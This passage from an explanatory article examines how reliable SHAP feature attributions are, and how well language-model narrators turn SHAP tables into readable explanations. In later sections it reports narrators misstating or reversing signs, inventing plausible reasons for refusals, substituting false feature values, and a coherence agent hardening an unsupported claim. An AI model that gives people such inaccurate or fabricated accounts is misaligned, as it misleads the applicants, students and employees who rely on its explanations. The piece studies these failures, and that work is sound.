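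They judge SHAP values by a standard from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is an abductive explanation if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, each 0 or 1:

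| x₁ | x₂ | Model output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, with an output of 1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. The only abductive explanation is therefore x₁ by itself, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

If all four rows are equally likely, the baseline is 0.75. The expected output is 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. The SHAP values follow from the two orders:

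- x₁ contributes 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 if it comes first and 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 if it comes second. Its SHAP value is 0.
- x₂ contributes 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5 if it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it comes second. Its SHAP value is +0.25.

SHAP assigns all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the relevant one. In a larger example by Létoffé and colleagues, only one of three features is relevant, and its SHAP value is again 0, while an irrelevant feature has a value of −0.5, the largest in magnitude in the table. They also describe examples with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem isn't limited to models with a few discrete values.

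The titles of the early papers, such as Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), suggest that Shapley values have no place in explanations. The group's later position is milder. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) blames the characteristic function, the game-theory name for *v*(*S*), and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* likewise says that the key issue is not the use of Shapley values as such. Shapley's rule divides up whatever *v* measures, and SHAP uses the expected prediction as *v*.

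Their repaired version sets *v*(*S*) to 1 if the features in *S* are sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the small example, *v* is 1 whenever *S* contains x₁. Adding x₁ therefore always raises *v* by 1 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the repaired scores are 1 and 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

### How well do the replies to this criticism work?

Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent paper that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but defends it because researchers have used it widely and it has contributed to many discoveries. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right, at least about individual signs, because a useful discovery based on a hundred SHAP values doesn't show which of them were misleading.

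One could also object that the criticism applies to only one definition of Shapley values. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this objection and responds that the definition is the well-established one, which Lundberg and Lee also used. Interventional SHAP wouldn't help here anyway, because the two features in the small example are independent and both versions therefore give the same values.

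A better reply is that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. *Null importance* (2026) supports this by showing that what a zero means depends entirely on the choice of *v*. It distinguishes between what a feature contributes when all the other features are known and what it contributes on average over all sets of known features. Relevance differs from both because it concerns what guarantees the output and doesn't involve a baseline.

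In the small example, the SHAP values correctly describe how the expected output goes from 0.75 to 1. Someone who learns x₂ = 1 first should expect a higher output. Learning x₁ = 1 raises the expectation in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so its average effect is zero. A SHAP value of zero can therefore mean that a feature's effects cancel, and reading it as "no influence" is a mistake.

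But the reply doesn't keep ordinary readers from misinterpreting SHAP values, even though the values are correct when carefully defined. A narrative based on these values would say that x₂ = 1 raised the output and would probably omit x₁. Most people would conclude that changing x₂ to 0 would lower the output, but it would stay at 1. Changing x₁ to 0 would raise the output to 1.5, which the SHAP values don't show.

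The repaired scores are never negative, which is a serious drawback for narratives. A sufficient set stays sufficient when another feature is added, so no feature can make a negative contribution. The scores can rank features by how much they help to guarantee a prediction, but they don't show whether a feature pushed it up or down, so a narrator that used them would have no signs to report.

They also depend on what counts as the same prediction. If the forest's output is "pass" or "fail", a feature that moves the probability from 62% to 59% may be irrelevant, because it never changes the class. If the output is a probability, the user must choose how large a change counts. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, offer finer scores that give partial credit to sets of features that rule out some of the changes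 in output. Those scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction either.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with the SHAP program's output on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top-ranked features. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but the averages on the tabular data ranged from about 0.05 to 0.84, so on some datasets the two methods mostly put the same features at the top. Where the methods disagree, the comparison can't show that SHAP incorrectly measures what it is meant to measure.

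### What happens if the feature changes a little?

People often want to know how a prediction would change if a feature were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values can't reliably show this. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

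In a model with only one feature, completeness forces the SHAP value to equal the prediction minus the baseline. This difference doesn't show whether the model's curve is rising or falling at the feature's value. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = x² − x, and that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 across the reference cases. The baseline is then 0.6. At x = 1 the prediction is 0, so the SHAP value is −0.6, even though the curve is rising there.

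Here the curve is rising at x = 1, so a slightly higher x would raise the prediction. But x is above its average and has a negative SHAP value, which suggests that higher values lower the prediction. The remedy that Ragodos and colleagues suggested, dividing by the distance from the average, gives −0.6, which also has the wrong sign. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a family of similar curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time.

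Their main theorem is more general. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, then for any SHAP value and any behaviour near the case at hand, some model has both. So no rule for reading SHAP values is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all these models. A random forest's output changes in steps, so it doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the one-feature argument works for steps as well as for smooth curves.

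The theorem covers the worst case, and SHAP might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To test this, the researchers trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, ten networks for each. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests, while simpler methods that use only the model's outputs near the case sometimes did much better.

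Part of this poor result probably comes from how the test used the SHAP values. It treated a larger value as evidence that increasing the feature would raise the output, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its average. This is the same misreading as with John's late payments, and it would fail about half the time even for a linear model. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients, a related method, did better when its starting point was each feature's minimum, which no value can be below. The theorem doesn't depend on this misreading, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that SHAP values would mislead a careful reader.

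SHAP also did poorly in a test of whether the size of a SHAP value alone shows if the output is sensitive to a feature at all. A feature close to its average can have a tiny SHAP value even when the output is highly sensitive to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing directly how the model's prediction changes when its inputs change. For family support, one extra prediction with "yes" in place of "no" shows how that change would affect this student's predicted chance. Testing many features at once takes more predictions. In their example with ten features, detecting small changes reliably takes about 20,000.

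*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a second impossibility result, for very simple functions in which only one group of features is correlated. It solves this by giving the whole group a single score. For the mathematics grades, test score and reading speed would together get one value of +0.5, and the two versions of SHAP would no longer disagree.

### Reference cases, sampling and retraining

SHAP programs usually work with a sample of reference cases, and sampling error can change a SHAP value's sign. Suppose a student's reading speed is 0.1, just above the average of 0. The exact interventional value is −0.5 × (0.1 − 0) = −0.05. With 100 randomly chosen reference students, the sample's average reading speed has a standard error of 0.1, so in about 16% of samples it exceeds the student's speed and the SHAP value is positive. With 1,000 reference students, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.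 Only small values are at risk in this example, so a narrative that covers the four features with the largest absolute SHAP values will usually avoid the problem.

Conditional SHAP also requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Chen and colleagues simulated a linear model with three features and found that the estimates converged more slowly as the correlations grew stronger. Correlation also brings the exact SHAP values closer together. If two features have weights of 2 and 3 and both equal 1, their SHAP values are 2 and 3 if the features are independent, but 2.4 and 2.6 if their correlation is 0.8.

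More sampling doesn't help if the reference cases are unsuitable. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) tested this on text, with a model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. With randomly drawn replacements for the missing words, the ranks of "plot" and "but" stayed misleading in most cases as the number of samples increased. In tabular data, as with the study hours earlier, different reference cases can reverse the sign of a SHAP value without either sign being wrong, so a reader needs to know which cases the table uses.

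Signs can also differ between models that are equally accurate. Suppose that the mathematics grade has a correlation of 0.48 with reading speed instead of 0.3, and everything else stays the same. The best linear model then ignores reading speed, but these two come very close to it:

| Model | Variation explained | Interventional SHAP of reading speed | Conditional SHAP of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
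| 0.52 × x₁ + 0.10 × x₂ | 35.6% | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| 0.68 × x₁ − 0.10 × x₂ | 35.6% | −0.10 | +0.21 |

The SHAP values are again for a student with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The two models predict 0.62 and 0.58 and are too similar in accuracy to favor either, but reading speed raises the prediction in one and lowers it in the other. Retraining on a new sample could easily move a school from one model to the other, which would reverse the explanation while hardly changing the predictions.

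Conditional SHAP gives reading speed a positive value in both models because it largely follows the correlations in the data, which are the same for both. This stability is useful for learning about students, but it hides a real difference between the models from a student who wants to know what the school's model did. Interventional SHAP gives the correct sign for each model, but because that sign reverses so easily, it is weak evidence about anything beyond that model.

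### A test on the inside of a language model

If someone can change a feature inside a system and watch the result, they can check directly whether SHAP has that feature's importance and direction right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that split the language model's internal activity into 32,768 separate features.

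The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers ran sentences from movie reviews through GPT-2 and trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the internal features whether a sentence was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
2. They computed SHAP values for the probes and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.
3. They increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

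The size of the SHAP values correlated moderately with the size of the measured effects, at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural network. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. The linear probe's plain weights had a much higher correlation for direction, 0.41.

The averaging explains much of this, so the result is weaker evidence against relying on SHAP signs than it first appears. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its reference average. The 2,000 sentences and the 100 reference sentences came from random parts of the same dataset, so the average difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. Multiplying the weights by these random signs destroys the weights' information about direction.

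Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP values for single cases, the kind a narrative uses. They switched off features in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's SHAP values. Among features that were active in the sentence, the average correlation for direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are weak, though clearly better than those for the averaged values, which were −0.31 and −0.44 in this test.

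Another reason the results are weak evidence about tabular data is that the SHAP values explained the probes, while the researchers measured the effects in GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that predicts sentiment but doesn't influence GPT-2's next word, in which case even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test. This mismatch doesn't arise when SHAP explains a random forest, because the forest itself makes the prediction. The study also covers only one language model, one layer and one task.

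Two of its lessons do apply to tables. First, agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that a sign is right. SHAP and two related methods agreed fairly well with each other about the neural-network probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects poorly. Second, a test that only checks whether SHAP finds the most important features can't show that their signs are reliable, because SHAP did better on importance than on direction.

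## Do language models report surprising signs as given?

A correct SHAP value helps a reader only if the explanation reports its sign correctly. In tests since 2024, larger language models have reported about 90 to 99% of signs as given in the SHAP table. But most signs are unsurprising, so a model can get many of them right without using the table. Language models do worse on surprising signs, and one small model reversed nearly all of them.

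### How a second model checks the signs

As mentioned earlier, a second language model extracts the signs from the finished narrative. This extractor also receives a description of the dataset and a list of the features, but not the SHAP values, and it returns +1 or −1 for each feature that the narrative explains. The score is then:

sign accuracy = features with the correct sign / features for which the extractor found a sign

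The sign of a SHAP value depends on which outcome is being explained, because a feature that raises the chance of passing lowers the chance of failing. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore instruct the narrator to describe every feature's influence in relation to the same outcome.

He and Martens print a narrative about a student that contains several errors. It gives weekend drinking a positive influence where the table has a negative one, so three of its four signs are correct, for a sign accuracy of 75%. It also swaps the ranks of going out and past failures, which puts two of the four features in the wrong place and lowers rank accuracy to 50%.

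Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, on 60 faulty narratives, which they produced by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before prompting the narrator. The check found errors in all 60. They then ran it on 60 narratives that members of their team had written by hand. It flagged eight, seven of which contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so there was one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

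The first test was easy to pass because shuffling usually changes several ranks and signs at once, and the check needed to find only one error per narrative. The result doesn't show how often the extractor would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct text.

The choice of extractor also affects the score. He and Martens had five language models extract the signs from the same 100 narratives, some of them several times, and sign accuracy ranged from 92.0% to 96.5%. A difference of two or three percentage points between narrators in separate studies therefore means little.

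More specifically, the extractor may make the same common-sense assumptions as the narrator. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference answer, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 among the humans. In one case, the answer correctly repeated a passage's claim that people can treat a toothache at home, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the same passage recommended motor oil.

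An extractor with this habit could read "the lack of family support helped" and still return a minus sign. The risk is greatest when the wording is vague, because the extractor has to choose +1 or −1 even if the feature's direction is never stated. Such errors would make narrators look worse at reporting surprising signs than they are. They are probably uncommon, since an extractor only has to report the stated direction, not judge whether it is true.

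### What happened when researchers inverted the table

High sign accuracy on ordinary tables doesn't show whether a narrator reports the table's signs or the signs one would expect without it, because the two usually agree. In December 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published an experiment that made the two differ. They took 60 cases, 20 each from the football, German Credit and student datasets, and reversed every sign and the order of importance before giving the tables to the narrator. Each feature kept its value, average and description.

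Suppose a student's three past failures have a SHAP value of −0.12, and the inverted table gives them a plus sign. A narrator that follows the table will write that the failures improved the student's chances. The program compares this with the original minus sign and marks it as wrong. A narrator that always followed the table would therefore score 0%, and any higher score is the percentage of signs that the narrator changed back.

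| Narrator | Sign accuracy, ordinary tables | Signs restored, inverted tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3–98.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.2% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.3–98.8% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 98.3–99.6% | 15.0–17.5% |

Across four runs of the same experiment, the narrators restored 15 to 31% of the inverted signs, or 36 to 75 of the 240 in each run. Accidental errors should have restored about 4% at most, or about 10 signs, because the least accurate narrator got 3.8% of the signs wrong on ordinary tables.

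Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspected that the narrators were correcting statements that sounded unreasonable, so they looked at which features had their signs restored in the student data. Past class failures had their signs restored at the highest rate. It is hard to see why more failures would help a student, whereas an active social life could plausibly help or hurt. The corrections also went in the intuitive direction, but this is weaker evidence. The researchers point out that the direction depends largely on whether the student's value is above or below average, so it was mostly settled in advance.

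Common sense may not be the only reason the narrator restored signs. The researchers changed only the table in the prompt, so the predicted probability stayed the same. If the forest predicted that a student would fail, the original signs would mostly have been negative and the inverted ones mostly positive. The narrator then had to explain a prediction of failure with features that mostly seemed to favour passing. Restoring a sign made the narrative agree with both the prediction and common sense, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two causes.

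The inverted tables were also much stranger than real ones, in which perhaps one sign in four is surprising. A narrator might stop following a table that is absurd throughout but report a single odd value as given. It might instead misreport a single odd value that doesn't fit the rest. Even with the inverted tables, the narrators reported about 70 to 85% of the signs as given, so their expectations only partly determined the text.

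Language models rarely get signs wrong on ordinary tabular data. He and Martens had DeepSeek-V3-0324 write 100 narratives in each of four runs and kept the worst run to have more errors to repair. In that run, 17 of 400 signs were wrong, an accuracy of 95.8%. Seven of the 17 were in the 20 narratives about students, and only one was in the 20 about German Credit. The researchers attributed some errors to counterintuitive influences and others to chance, but a reader can't tell which caused an error from the reversed sign alone.

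### Five narrators explain 400 refusals

A much larger test appeared in November 2026. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, wanted to know whether narrators explain decisions equally well to different groups of people. They trained random forests on four datasets and picked 100 people from each who would receive bad news:

| Dataset | The forest predicts | Decision |
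|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | Loan refused |
| Saudi employees | Leaving the company | Promotion refused |
| Portuguese students | Failing the final year | Mandatory remedial classes |
| US law school applicants | Failing the bar exam | Admission refused |

People do make the first decision with such data, but the researchers invented the other three for the experiment. They kept sex, age, race and similar attributes out of the forests, so these attributes never had a SHAP value, but some conditions included them in the narrator's prompt.

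The prompt listed the person's feature values, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three features with the largest SHAP values, with a note that a positive SHAP value pushed toward the bad outcome and a negative one toward the good outcome. The narrator then had up to 250 words to tell the person why the decision went against them, how each of the three features contributed and what to do next.

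With sex, age and the other attributes included in the prompt, the sign accuracy was:

| Narrator | Credit | Employees | Students | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
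| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% |

The extractor was Grok 4.20, from a company that made none of the narrators. The researchers checked its output by hand for 100 narratives and found it fully correct for 94. Only one of the six errors concerned a sign. The gap between the best and worst narrators is far too large to come from extraction errors.

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a favourable feature, one that had lowered the predicted risk, as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, made this error with 51 to 59% of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

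The averages in the table don't show how poorly the small models did on favourable features. The published error rates imply that roughly 40% of the features were favourable. A narrator that ignored the signs and called every feature a reason for refusal would therefore have a sign accuracy of about 60%, not far below GPT-4o mini's 71%.

The 86% also depends on the study's design, because every narrative explained a refusal. Narrators might just as easily present unfavourable features as strengths when they explain an approval, but the study didn't test this.

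### Favourable values that sound bad

The German Credit dataset had the lowest average sign accuracy. Having no checking account, no or unknown savings, or a "critical" credit history sounds bad, but each lowered the predicted risk. These three values caused 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described their influence correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described it correctly in 80 to 94% of cases, which leaves an error rate of 6 to 20%, compared with 1.4% and 5.6% overall.

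At least one of the three values, the "critical" history, sounds bad only because the 1994 code table has the wrong labels. GPT-4o mini wrote that a critical credit history counted against an applicant, which is true of critical credit histories in general, but the forest did not count it against the applicant.

The more accurate models repeated the wrong label instead. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an applicant who asked for a 48-month loan. The applicant had repaid every loan at the bank, but the narrative describes their credit history as "critical". It correctly reports that this history helped, and adds that over 40% of approved borrowers have the same history. The narrative has perfect scores for sign, rank and value despite the wrong label.

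The prompt may have caused some of the other reversals. It compared each feature value with the average among accepted people, whereas SHAP compares it with the reference cases. Suppose a student has 4 absences, accepted students average 3 and the reference students average 5. The student would probably get a favourable SHAP value for having fewer absences than the reference average. But the narrator is given only the accepted average for comparison, and 4 absences against an average of 3 looks like a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't test this possibility, and it can't explain reversals for feature values that nearly everyone in the accepted group shares.

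### Why women received more reversed signs

The clearest case of expectations overriding the table comes from the employee data. Having 1 to 5 years of work experience lowered the predicted chance of leaving for every employee in the sample who had it, but GPT-4o mini wrote in 37 of 39 cases that it raised that chance. Its explanation that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment" sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP value.

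The model made this mistake for both men and women, but it affected more women. In the sample, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had 1 to 5 years of experience. GPT-4o mini reported the sign of the most important feature correctly for 37% of the women and 70% of the men.

A rough calculation shows how much of this gap the experience feature could explain. Suppose the narrator always got the most important sign wrong for people with 1 to 5 years of experience and always got it right for everyone else. It would then be correct for 47% of the women and 74% of the men, a gap of 27 percentage points. The real gap was 33 or 34 points, so most of it could come from this one mistake, even if the narrator treated the sexes identically. (The calculation assumes that experience was the most important feature for all these people, which may not be true.)

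The same problem occurred with younger employees. Of those aged 21 to 30, 69% had 1 to 5 years of experience, compared with 16% of older employees. The most important sign was correct for 34% of the younger group and 67% of the older group.

To test whether age itself affected the narrator's accuracy, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the age in the prompt. When they described the younger employees as older, sign accuracy for the most important feature barely changed, from 34% to 32%. But accuracy was much higher for employees who really were older than for younger ones given a false age, at 68% against 31%. The difference therefore came from the other feature values in the prompt.

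This is why removing sex or age from the prompt doesn't correct the signs. The narrator could reverse the sign without being told that an employee was a woman. It did so because the prompt gave her experience as 1 to 5 years, and it can't explain the influence of experience without that value. The same errors would disadvantage women even if nobody had recorded their sex.

The evidence is stronger for age than for sex, because the researchers' relabelling result for this error concerns age. With the attributes removed from the prompt, the gap in sign errors between women and men is not among the differences that remained statistically significant. The gap may have shrunk, or the sample of 100 employees may have been too small to detect it.

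In other data, gaps in sign accuracy did appear with the attributes removed, but they had a different cause. Mistral Large got 92% of the signs right for students in good health but only 83% for those in poor health, although the prompt didn't mention health. For Ministral 14B, the figures were 75% and 56%.

### When the table gives no reason for the refusal

For a third of the students, all three features in the table favoured passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large often described some of these features as risks. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". All three features favoured passing for 44% of students in poor health and 25% of the others, so students in poor health received more of these errors.

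Common sense can't explain this reversal, because a clean record is an advantage. The plus sign the narrator substituted conflicts with the table and with what people know about students, but it fits the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues conclude that a narrator will invent a reason when nothing in the prompt seems to support the decision.

Every important feature can be favourable even when the decision is not, because SHAP values are measured from the baseline, while the decision depends on a threshold. In the student data, students were assigned to remedial classes if their predicted chance of failing was at least 10%. The researchers set the thresholds so that enough people would receive an unfavourable decision. Suppose the baseline was 20% and a student's predicted chance of failing was 14%. The student's features together lowered the predicted risk by 6 percentage points, but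 it was still above the 10% threshold.

A correct narrative could say that the student's record lowered the predicted risk, but not below the 10% limit. The prompt included the predicted risk of 14% and the 10% limit but not the baseline, so it didn't show that an average student would have had a higher risk. The narrator had to explain an unfavorable decision using only factors that lowered the risk. Adding the baseline to the prompt might prevent some of these errors, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 97.7% of the students' signs correctly without it.

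GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. For some employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced the employee's real value with the most common value among accepted employees, then adapted the explanation to fit.

Hiding the attributes made this worse. GPT-4o mini replaced the value in 6 of 38 cases with them and in 20 of 38 without them. The share of correctly stated feature values fell from 95.6% to 84.2% for women and from 94.8% to 81.5% for employees aged 21 to 30. Van den Bulck and colleagues don't explain why, and the effect may be peculiar to this model and prompt, but it shows that removing personal data from a prompt can introduce new errors.

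### Differences that accurate signs don't prevent

The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences between groups or conditions in how accurately the narratives reported signs, ranks and values. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a difference to show up. A company that chooses a small model to save money, or to keep applicants' data on its own computers, may therefore give some groups worse explanations.

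Even with accurate signs, the narratives differed by applicants' race. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white applicants that their race and gender had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the researchers described the non-white applicants as white, that share fell to 10%.

These disclaimers were true, since the forest didn't use race or gender, but they took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

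The tone of the narratives could also depend on the label. In the student data, GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positive narratives for boys than for girls, judging by counts of positive and negative words. Describing the girls as boys lowered the tone scores of their narratives to the boys' level. Hiding the attributes mostly solved the problem for disclaimers and tone, because the attributes themselves caused it in these cases.

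Only the two most accurate narrators, with the attributes hidden, showed no significant differences between groups. Smaller differences could still exist, since each dataset contributed only 100 people and the researchers used one prompt template.

### Do newer models make fewer of these mistakes?

A model's size seems to affect its accuracy more than its age does. Ministral 14B, from December 2025, reported 76% of the signs correctly, while GPT-4.1, a larger model from April 2025, reported 94% correctly. Accuracy also roughly followed price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per word of input as GPT-4o mini.

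The 2024 and 2026 results should not be compared directly. Mistral Large 2 got at least 98% of the signs right in 2024, while its successor got 90% right in 2026. But the 2026 test consisted entirely of refusals, included many favourable features and used a different prompt, all of which probably made it harder.

The five narrators were not the strongest models available when Van den Bulck and colleagues generated the narratives in late October 2026. The researchers used a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their manuscript. They expect accuracy to keep improving, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's average accuracy already leaves little room for improvement. It would be most useful to test newer models on values that sound bad, where Sonnet 4.6 still makes errors.

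He and Martens tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but mostly by having them revise DeepSeek-V3-0324's drafts after feedback on the errors. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how these models handle a surprising sign on their first attempt.

### When a prompt conflicts with what a model has learned

A prompt can contradict what a language model learned from its training text. Researchers had studied this conflict before anyone tested narrators on SHAP tables, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that it explains why the narrators restored the signs.

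The comparison is inexact because a document that names the wrong director of a film contradicts a fact, while a surprising SHAP value conflicts with general knowledge only if the narrator misreads it as a claim about the world. Human readers often make this mistake.

Experiments on such conflicts have produced very different results, and Sun and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on the task. They first recorded each model's own answer to a question, such as what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then gave it a passage that supported this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly, for example by attributing the grooves to a dance party.

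When the models only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted what they had learned in training. When they had to answer questions using the passage alone, every model did worse with contradictory passages. GPT-5.2, a more advanced model, had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points between passages that agreed with its training and absurd ones.

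A language model can state the sign of a SHAP value almost by copying it, but it needs general knowledge to suggest a reason for the sign. If the results of Sun and colleagues carry over, asking for reasons should make sign reversals more common, because the model then draws on the knowledge that contradicts the sign. One could test this by giving a narrator the same table with and without the request for reasons.

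In the closest existing comparison, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave language models the same data with a shorter prompt, and sign accuracy fell from 96–99% to 77–92%. This doesn't isolate the effect of asking for less explanation, because the shorter prompt also gave less guidance on how to report ranks and signs. The loss of guidance could easily have outweighed any benefit from asking for less explanation.

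The wording of the task can affect a model's answer more than how well the model knows the fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed models a single false statement, such as who directed a film, and then asked them about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time. It did so 85% of the time when it had first answered from its own knowledge, and 8% of the time when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge instead of the text it was given. These are short factual questions from one researcher's preprint, so the percentages don't carry over to narratives. The results still suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6's high sign accuracy may depend on a prompt that presents the SHAP table as authoritative.

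Feature names alone may lead a language model to expect a particular sign. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked small language models whether features such as a company's debts would raise or lower the models' own predictions. The answers often disagreed with the SHAP values computed for the same models, and the researchers suspect that associations with words like "profit" and "liabilities" are the cause.

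Earlier research found attention heads, components of a language model that pass information between words, that seemed to specialise in either supplying stored knowledge or following the prompt. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt changes slightly. Turning down the heads that supply stored knowledge might therefore make a narrator accept one surprising sign but fail on the next.

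## What if the narrator keeps the sign but invents the reason?

A narrative can report every sign, rank and feature value correctly and still mislead readers with invented reasons. The automatic check doesn't cover these reasons, even though the narrator is prompted to give them. The problem is worst when a sign is surprising, because a reader who would otherwise question the sign may accept it if the narrative gives a reason.

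### A student with no absences

One student in He and Martens's data had no absences, which lowered the predicted chance of passing. The narrator reported the sign correctly, but added that the model expected some absences and that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors".

The system also includes a coherence agent, a language model that suggests edits to make the narrative read more smoothly. It called this sentence convoluted and proposed a new version, parts of which have no basis in the table:

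| Statement in the proposed version | Basis in the SHAP table |
|---|---|
| The student had zero absences | Feature value |
| This worked against the student | Sign of the SHAP value |
| That is surprising | None; a judgment about what readers expect |
| Passing students typically have some absences | None; the table gives only the average for all students |
| "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors" | None |

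The last statement is the actual explanation, and it is almost impossible to check. A random forest takes only the recorded features as input. It could use absences as a stand-in for something unrecorded, much as the pneumonia models used asthma, but a SHAP value doesn't show whether it did. Calling the factors "unmeasured" also means nobody can look for them in the dataset.

The edit also made the claim stronger. The first version said perfect attendance "may" signal something about the student, while the second states as fact what the model associates with it. The coherence agent's prompt contained the narrative but not the SHAP table, so the agent had no information about the forest whose workings it was describing. Both versions give the correct sign. The extractor collects a one-sentence summary of each reason, but the program doesn't compare it with anything.

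Even the phrase "perfect attendance" goes beyond what the table shows. A zero could also mean the student had dropped out and the school had stopped recording absences, just as a heart rate of 0 in the pneumonia data often meant nobody had measured it. This is only a guess too, but someone could check it against school records.

### A borrower who had repaid on time

Martens and colleagues print a narrative about a rejected loan applicant. The applicant's credit history, "existing credits paid back duly till now", counted against the application. According to the narrative, the negative value "suggests that the AI notes some risk associated with this factor". This only repeats the sign in words that sound like a reason, and a reader could conclude that the model treats prompt repayment as a risk.

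A more ordinary explanation is that the applicant's credit history, though good, was slightly worse than average. In the regression by Binder and colleagues, this category has a coefficient of −0.51 for bad risk, while the average over all 1,000 borrowers is about −0.79. Martens and colleagues explained a random forest, not this regression, so the calculation doesn't prove that the same comparison produced their SHAP value. Counting how often borrowers in each category defaulted could test this.

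The same narrative says the applicant lives in "their own house", although the input lists the housing as rented. A program can catch this error by looking up the feature value, but it can't catch an invented reason that way.

### Can a program recognise an unreasonable reason?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score the reasons automatically with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is to a language model. The language model gives each word (or part of a word) a probability based on the words before it. If a text has *N* words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

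perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

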